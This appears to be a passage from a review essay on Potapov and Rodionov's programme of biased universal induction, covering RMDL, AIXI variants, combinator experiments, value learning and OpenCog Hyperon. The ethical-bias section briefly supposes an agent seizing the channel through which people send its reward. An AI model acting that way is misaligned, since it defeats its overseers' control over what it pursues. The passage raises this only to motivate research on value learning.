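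Greedy construction may be less harmful than the authors feared. Franz and colleagues proved that always removing the shortest feature gives a total description close to the Kolmogorov complexity of the string. Their result does not transfer directly, because their method passes on everything a feature leaves unexplained, whereas Potapov and Rodionov's higher levels ignore the deviations as noise. The result also concerns description length rather than search time. On some reference machines, the shortest feature of many strings is a copy of the universal machine, so all the real searching remains to be done after that feature is found.

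### The price of a single model

Potapov and Rodionov kept one world model "for the sake of simplicity" and left the consequences to a companion paper in the same proceedings (Bach, Goertzel and Iklé, 2012, *Artificial General Intelligence*). *Differences between Kolmogorov Complexity and Solomonoff Probability* (Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov, 2012) concludes that an intelligent agent should not give up its many models unnecessarily.

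The companion paper's main experiment used the yearly record of sunspots. The search program trained small neural networks on the data up to 1979 and scored each network by its description length *L*. Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov then compared the best network's forecasts with the average forecasts of all the networks found during the search, each weighted by 2^(-*L*). In the three best runs, averaging lowered the mean squared error by between 4 and 12 per cent for 1980 to 1988, and by between 6 and 23 per cent for 1980 to 2001. Averaging took almost no extra computation, since the search had already produced the other networks.

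In the same experiment, the researchers changed the function that each artificial neuron computes, and the error for 1980 to 2001 fell from around 3,000 to 529. Averaging in the earlier networks then lowered it only to 506. Choosing a suitable family of models mattered far more here than keeping several of them, which is rather good evidence for bias. Averaging did more on a financial series, where the good models disagreed sharply. Three sets of networks had errors of 0.157, 0.264 and 0.097, and combining them reduced the error to 0.067.

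Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proved that predictions based only on the shortest program converge to the truth if the world is computable and deterministic. If the world is partly random, they can fail to converge at all, while Solomonoff's mixture still succeeds. Hutter did not suggest that this failure occurs with sequences met in practice.

A model that predicts probabilities does better. Poland and Hutter (2005) proved in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that two-part MDL converges in random worlds if the true model is among the candidates, but possibly very slowly. If the true model has an initial weight of *w*, the total squared error of the mixture is at most ln(1/*w*). *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* reports that the corresponding bound for MDL is of the order of 1/*w*. For a weight of 2^(-20), the bounds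 are about 14 for the mixture and about a million for MDL. The MDL bound is a worst case, but some model classes do reach it.

An agent with one model also has no reason to explore. The two-lever example shows this if the rewards are different. The shorter program still has a weight of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2, but both now predict a reward of 1 from the left lever. For the right lever, the shorter program predicts 0 and the longer one predicts 10. AIXI expects 2 from the right lever and tries it. The single-model agent uses only the shorter program, so it expects 0 from the right lever and pulls the left one. It receives 1, as both programs predicted, so it never discovers its mistake.

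Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov observed the same tendency in a simple environment with a few states. An agent that used only its best model repeated whichever action had worked before and rarely returned to one that had once gone badly. To counter this, they group similar models into an "uncertain model", which keeps the structure the models share and a summary of how their parameters vary. An agent with this bias tried more varied actions. It received slightly less reward at first and sometimes overtook the single-model agent later, though the paper gives no figures.

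So the published equation discards something the group considered essential. They had already warned in the preprint against simply reducing the number of models. But the flaw can be repaired, as *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013) shows. This paper, on how agents might learn human values, puts *S* into AIXI's equation and keeps the weighted sum, which now runs over sets of segment models.

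### How much universality survives

In the preprint, Potapov and colleagues present RMDL as their clearest example of a bias that makes a universal agent faster while keeping it universal, but the Oxford paper proves much less.

It does show that a representation can be carried over to a different reference machine. When *S* is prefixed with the interpreter *u* from the invariance result, it does on machine *V* exactly what it did on *U*, and every item keeps the same description length. The choice of machine therefore affects how hard it is to find *S*, but not which models the agent prefers once it has an equivalent *S*.

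But Potapov and Rodionov allow *S* to be Turing-incomplete. They rely on the agent to build its representations from the full space of programs and to change them during its life. An agent whose *S* covers only straight lines can learn about circles only by replacing *S*, and they give no rule for when it should replace it. In the 2013 paper they admit that a representation built from early experience will stop being optimal for new data, and that arbitrary changes to it would disturb the values the agent has learned for its states.

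A simple safeguard would be to reserve the first bit of every description, where 1 could mean "use the special code" and 0 "run what follows as an ordinary program". Describing any computable pattern within a segment would then take only one extra bit, plus a fixed amount for the switch. The definition permits such a representation but doesn't require it.

Patterns that cross segments are harder to preserve, and Potapov and Rodionov concede in a parenthesis that their way of segmenting the history is "not universal". For example, a radio signal might contain 1,000 random bits and return unchanged an hour later, in another segment. With a fixed *S*, the agent finds no shorter description of the bits in either segment, so it puts them in δ as noise. The next level ignores δ, so the agent never detects the repetition. AIXI would find it easily, because a program for the whole history can store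 the bits once and print them twice. As written, the hierarchy therefore violates universality, even if Potapov and Rodionov meant to avoid this.

A representation helps the agent find a model that explains its observations. The agent chooses its own actions and doesn't have to explain them, so shorter descriptions of past actions bring no comparable saving. Ready-made routines that shorten planning could still take objects that the representation describes as input, as in "open the door". Potapov and Rodionov think such routines are worthwhile only if they don't increase the number of sequences the agent has to compare. The criterion they lacked would have to include the computation the search requires.

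The same omission affects the whole principle. RMDL measures length, but the purpose of a representation is to save time. Splitting the history usually makes the total description longer, and the agent accepts this in return for a cheaper search. A measure based on length alone registers only the loss. Potapov and Rodionov therefore propose to rebuild RMDL on Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time *t* to its length:

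$$Kt(\alpha)=\min_{p:\,U(p)=\alpha}\,[\,l(p)+\log_2 t(p)\,]$$

Levin search finds a program in roughly 2^*Kt* time, so *Kt* also reflects how long the program takes to find. Potapov and his co-authors did not work out the new version of RMDL, but one natural form would add the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of every description. Suppose a 590-bit representation takes 2^30 steps to rebuild an image, and a 600-bit one takes 2^10. If the image descriptions are equally long under both, plain RMDL picks the slower representation because it is 10 bits shorter. Adding the logarithm for each of ten images brings the slower one to 590 + 300 = 890 bits and the faster one to 600 + 100 = 700.

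Researchers have since developed a related measure for machine learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) considers only programs that run within a time limit *T* and looks for the one with the shortest two-part description of the data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) writes this as

$$MDL_T(D)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\big\{\,l(P)+\mathbb{E}_D[-\log_2 p_P(D)]\,\big\}$$

where 𝒫_T is the set of programs that meet the limit and *p_P*(*D*) is the probability that program *P* gives to the data *D*. The length of the winning program, called epiplexity, measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find. This suits a learner with a known budget. But a fixed limit excludes every slower program, however much data supports it, whereas Levin's measure only makes slow programs more expensive. For an agent that must remain universal, Levin's is the better fit.

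## Later experiments and how other researchers received the work

From 2013, Potapov and Rodionov tested parts of their programme on small problems. They began with the reference machine, because the choice of programming language is the simplest bias a universal learner can have.

### Adding symbols to a tiny language

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators*, used combinatory logic, a minimal language in which each symbol, or combinator, has a rule for rearranging the items that follow it. Two combinators are enough to express any computable function:

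$$K\,x\,y\to x,\qquad S\,x\,y\,z\to x\,z\,(y\,z)$$

If 0 and 1 serve as data, S10(01) becomes 1(01)(0(01)), which without the brackets is the string 101001. Adding combinators amounts to changing the reference machine, because it makes some programs shorter.

For each target string, the computer evolved programs to print it. The computer kept a population of 2,000 programs and produced 4,000 new ones per round by swapping parts between programs and making random changes. Programs survived if they were short and reproduced the string accurately. The population usually settled within 500 rounds.

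The first target was a short string of zeros. With only S, K, 0 and 1, the search typically found programs that print the right number of zeros and stop. When the string was much longer, up to 80 zeros, the search also found programs that print zeros forever, but only in about 27 per cent of runs. After the researchers added four more combinators (I, C, B and W), every run on the short string found such a program within a few tens of rounds. The two success rates are not directly comparable because the strings differed in length.

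The endless program was SWW(B0) or an equivalent. It uses two of the new rules, W *x y* → *x y y* and B *x y z* → *x* (*y z*):

$$SWW(B0)\to W(B0)(W(B0))\to B0(W(B0))(W(B0))\to 0\,(W(B0)(W(B0)))$$

The last expression is a 0 followed by the second expression again, so the zeros never end. With 01 in place of 0, the same program prints 010101 and so on, and the search found that version in 50 to 100 rounds. Another combinator, Y, builds repetition into the language through the rule Y *x* → *x* (Y *x*). With S, K and Y, the search found Y(01) in one or two rounds. It took at least twice as long when I, C, B and W were also available, since there were more symbols to try.

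The ranking reversed on a harder string, which consisted of 25 random bits followed by the first 20 of them again. The natural continuation was therefore the last five of the 25. The minimal set always produced an exact program, and usually the right continuation. The extended set succeeded in only about 60 per cent of runs, although its programs were shorter. Adding Y to the minimal set gave even worse results, because the population filled up with very short programs that printed the wrong string.

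Potapov and Rodionov concluded that nobody can choose the best set in advance, because it depends on both the task and the search method. This complicates a theory that measures bias by program length. Levin search finds the shorter of two equally fast programs first. A genetic search also needs partly correct programs that lead towards the answer, and a language that shortens the answer may not provide them. The RMDL principle, which ranks representations by length, could therefore rank first the set that makes the search fail more often.

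The experiments had little success beyond repetition. When the target was a string with ever longer stretches of zeros, fewer than 20 per cent of runs found a program that reproduced it, and those programs continued it wrongly. The researchers also changed the sets by hand, and left for later work the task of building a learner that could extend its own language.

### Learning what others value

In their 2013 paper on ethical bias, Potapov and Rodionov returned to the problem of motivation. An agent that maximizes a fixed reward may get it in ways nobody wanted, for example by seizing the channel through which people send the reward. Potapov and Rodionov wanted the agent to value states of the world instead, and to use rewards only to learn which states are good. AIXI's models are whole programs, with no separate states that it could value. A representation provides such states, because the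 short model of each segment of history can serve as one.

They also give AIXI a standard form for models of a world that contains *N* other agents:

$$\tilde q=q_{env},\ \{\tilde p^{(i)},\,xy^{(i)}_{<k}\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Here *q_env* is a program for everything that is not an agent, *p̃*^(*i*) is a program for agent *i*, and *xy*^(*i*) is that agent's presumed history of observations and actions. With *N* = 0 this is ordinary AIXI, so the form excludes no model that AIXI could use. When other agents exist, the form makes good models shorter and easier to learn. Potapov and Rodionov call this an "ethical bias" and treat it as part of cognitive bias. But modeling what people want does not make an agent want the same thing, so designers have to add a separate rule that makes it adopt those people's values.

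The paper's experiments use Markov environments, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The first had a starting state and ten levels of five states each. The agent moved up one level at a time and then returned to the start. The ordinary rewards, between 0 and 1, did not indicate that one state on the last level was dangerous. During a training period, a "social" reward of −100 marked the danger. Then the social reward stopped and the ordinary rewards changed at random, so the agent had to keep learning.

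One version of the agent saved the values *Q'* that it had learned during training. Afterwards it replaced each reward *r* with

$$r+(1-\gamma)\,\gamma_m\,Q'(s,a)$$

where *s* is the state, *a* is the action, γ is the weight the agent gives to future rewards, and γ_m sets the strength of the old lessons. The table gives the paper's percentages for how often the agents ended up in the dangerous state.

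| Environment | Social reward continues | Social reward stops | Social reward stops, agent uses saved values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcomes | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Random outcomes | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Random outcomes, regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The saved values worked about as well as a permanent teacher. But the danger stayed in one place, so the agent never had to recognize a new danger by its resemblance to the old one. The proposal requires generalized states for that kind of recognition, and the experiment does not include them.

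Two further tests involved a second agent. In the first, the researchers compared the length of the best description of the history with and without another agent in the model. The two-agent model was longer at first because it has to specify the other agent's rewards, but it became shorter after enough cycles, so another agent can be detected in principle. The researchers used the correct model of the second agent and did not search for it.

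In the second test, the first agent had to help the other without seeing its actions or rewards. It repeated one action in a given state for a while and counted how often that state came up again. It took a higher count to mean that the other agent liked the result. The other agent then earned almost as much reward as when the first agent could see its rewards. In a more complex world, this estimate could mislead, because an agent may keep returning to a state it dislikes if it doesn't know how to avoid it.

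Potapov and Rodionov leave open what should count as an agent and how to combine the values of agents who disagree. They also ask whether an empathic agent might model the whole universe as an agent and adopt its goals, and whether that would be safe.

### From general search to trained shortcuts

In 2014 they developed their next idea, specialization. Specializing a program means fixing one of its inputs in advance and building a faster program for that case. For instance, an interpreter can run any program in its language, and specializing it to a single program gives a compiled version of that program.

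Potapov and Rodionov (2017), in *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization*, apply this to learning. Let *S* be a general search that takes a model μ of how data arise, together with some data *x*, and returns the best explanation. Specializing *S* to μ gives a program ν that produces the same answers without the search:

$$\nu[x]=S(\mu,x)\quad\text{for every }x$$

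For example, *S* could fit a straight line to some points by trying every slope and height. If μ allows only straight lines, ν can be the textbook formula that calculates both at once. On this view, an ordinary machine-learning method is universal induction specialized to a narrow class of models. In the 2014 experiments, again in combinatory logic, finding regularities shared by many strings became considerably faster.

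Complete specialization is impossible if μ is a universal machine, so the two researchers looked for a way to specialize partially. In a genetic search, the crossover step combines two candidate solutions into a new one, normally without regard to the problem. They trained a neural network to do this step using a description of the problem as well as the two candidates. They compared this method with ordinary genetic search and with a second network that had to output the answer directly.

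The first task was to find the lowest point of a quadratic function of five variables. The direct network gave fairly good answers, and trained crossover was both faster and more precise than ordinary genetic search. On systems of five linear equations, the direct network failed. Trained crossover needed only a few rounds, far fewer than ordinary genetic search, but its final answers were slightly less precise. The direct network did best on the third task, which was to read 20 labelled points and produce a rule for classifying new ones. Its rules were right 98.45 per cent of the time, compared with 98.37 per cent for a standard software library.

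The right amount of specialization thus depended on the problem, as the best set of combinators had. The networks did badly on problems outside their training range. The quadratic task needs only a division, but the networks memorized examples and interpolated between them instead of learning to divide. A network with one parent did about as well as one with two, so the crossover itself contributed little.

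The design also puts universality at risk. Ordinary genetic search makes random changes after crossover, which lets it reach solutions that crossover would miss. Potapov and Rodionov made these changes before the network performed crossover, so the network produced every new candidate. If the network cannot produce the right answer, more searching will not help. Letting a few candidates bypass the network would fix this with little loss of efficiency.

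### Joining forces with OpenCog

By 2018 Potapov and Rodionov both worked with SingularityNET, an organization closely connected with Goertzel's OpenCog. That year, they and their colleagues applied specialization to vision in *Vision System for AGI* (2018). A generative model can produce images from descriptions of scenes, while a discriminative model maps an image directly to a label or description. Potapov and his colleagues regard discriminative models as reflexes, fast but hard to use outside their original task, and therefore as narrow AI.

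They trained image recognizers on eight handwritten digits. Six appeared at every angle, but 3 and 4 appeared only within 45 degrees of upright. A capsule network, a recent design, identified 99 per cent of the 3s and 4s in that range but only about 1 per cent of those roughly upside down. A variant identified 13 per cent of the upside-down ones, close to random guessing among eight digits, so training on rotated versions of the other six digits had not enabled either network to recognize upside-down 3s and 4s reliably.

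Their remedy is to combine both kinds of model, so that reflexes propose interpretations and a generative model checks them. They see no reason to make a machine discover the geometry of space from scratch if designers can build it in or teach it to the machine beforehand. This approach applies the preprint's idea of cognitive bias to an engineering problem.

Potapov (2018) extended the plan to a whole mind in *Universality and efficient inference*, a talk in Moscow. The plan relies on probabilistic programming, in which a program makes random choices and the system infers from observed results which choices probably led to them. If the program writes other programs at random, this inference is a form of universal induction. General inference methods are very slow, so Potapov wanted a knowledge store that would hold fast, specialized models and learn which to use. He proposed OpenCog because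 its knowledge representation is Turing-complete. His plan would combine the two approaches that the preprint had contrasted.

Potapov then became one of the main developers of Hyperon, the redesigned OpenCog. He says in *OpenCog Hyperon* that Hyperon contains no implementation of universal induction or AIXI, although the information-theoretic approach was part of the motivation. He thinks Hyperon may suit experiments with extensions of AIXI.

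### Little response from outside

The preprint attracted little attention from other researchers. Its first two authors wrote two of the papers that cite it, the 2013 papers on combinators and ethical bias. The clearest outside use of the group's work is by Arthur Franz, an independent researcher in Odessa, and it concerns the later experiments.

Franz (2015), in *Toward Tractable Universal Induction Through Recursive Program Learning*, cites the combinator paper once, in a list of practical approaches to finding programs from data. His own aim was to build a learner that masters all simple sequences before attempting complex ones. His program compressed every sequence that two-state Turing machines could produce, and about 80 per cent of a sample from three-state machines.

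In the second, more substantial case, Franz and colleagues credit the 2014 specialization paper with inspiring the central idea of incremental compression, which is to pair a function that shortens data with one that rebuilds it. They implemented their theory in a program called WILLIAM, which can predict simple sequences, recognize geometric shapes and, when attached to AIXI, play noughts and crosses without being programmed for the game. They admit that their method may not be universal, since it works best on data that divide into features of moderate size. They suggest it may instead be "a compression theory for our universe", an idea close to the preprint's cognitive bias.

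In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel describes a "mind-world correspondence principle", by which an efficient mind should contain patterns that match those of its environment and goals. If a world is organized in levels, for instance, the mind should be too. This agrees with the preprint, but he presents it as his own idea, from a few years after 2008. Leike and Hutter's theorem about bad reference machines is also relevant to the programme, but it concerns AIXI in general.

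### The forecast of 2018

In his Moscow talk, Potapov predicted that any approach that did not even try to solve efficient universal induction was "most likely doomed to result in yet another narrow AI". He was thinking partly of deep learning, whose usual models were Turing-incomplete, needed large training sets and were poor at reasoning and planning. He made an exception for networks with external memory, in which he saw a trend towards universal induction. But he doubted that gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, was enough to learn algorithms.

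Five years later, *OpenCog Hyperon* still classed large language models as narrow "in a principled sense". It acknowledged that these models could do a very broad range of tasks, but attributed this to the breadth of their training data, beyond which it said they generalized only slightly. Its example of a serious weakness was the multi-step reasoning needed for groundbreaking theorems. That example is out of date, because by late 2026 systems built on neural networks had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. They also often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

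One reading is that the forecast was wrong. Developers trained networks to predict text and then to carry out tasks, mostly without thinking of this as universal induction, and the networks learned their bias from the data. To see how much such a bias helps, suppose a program is 100 tokens long (the word fragments a language model handles) and there are 50,000 possible tokens. Blind guessing would produce the program with a probability of about 10^(-470). A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 would write it about once in 38,000 attempts. Potapov and colleagues were right that an efficient agent needs a huge bias, but they expected designers to supply it one cognitive function at a time, and most of it came from training instead.

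The other reading is that networks succeeded by acquiring the universality Potapov asked for. A system that can write a program, run it, compare the output with the data and try again is searching a Turing-complete space, with the network as its heuristic. Some researchers also pursue universal prediction directly. Grau-Moya (2024) tries to approach Solomonoff induction, the theoretical ideal, through meta-learning, training a network on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. The main challenge is finding a broad enough range of tasks, and an obvious candidate is the output of random programs on a universal machine. In Potapov's terms, such a network is a partial specialization of universal induction.

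The second reading supports his view of what a general system must be able to represent, but it gives less support to his forecast. He was predicting what would happen to approaches that did not try to solve universal induction, and developers who connected a language model to a code interpreter were mostly trying to make it more useful. If every system that can run code counts as an attempt to solve universal induction, the forecast rules out very little.

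Such systems are also not universal in the strict sense, which requires every possible model to keep some weight. A standard language model gives every token, and therefore every program within its length limit, a probability above zero. But developers often discard the least likely tokens when they generate text, which can rule out a correct but surprising program. Potapov and co-authors warned against this kind of exclusion in the preprint, although it has not kept these systems narrow.
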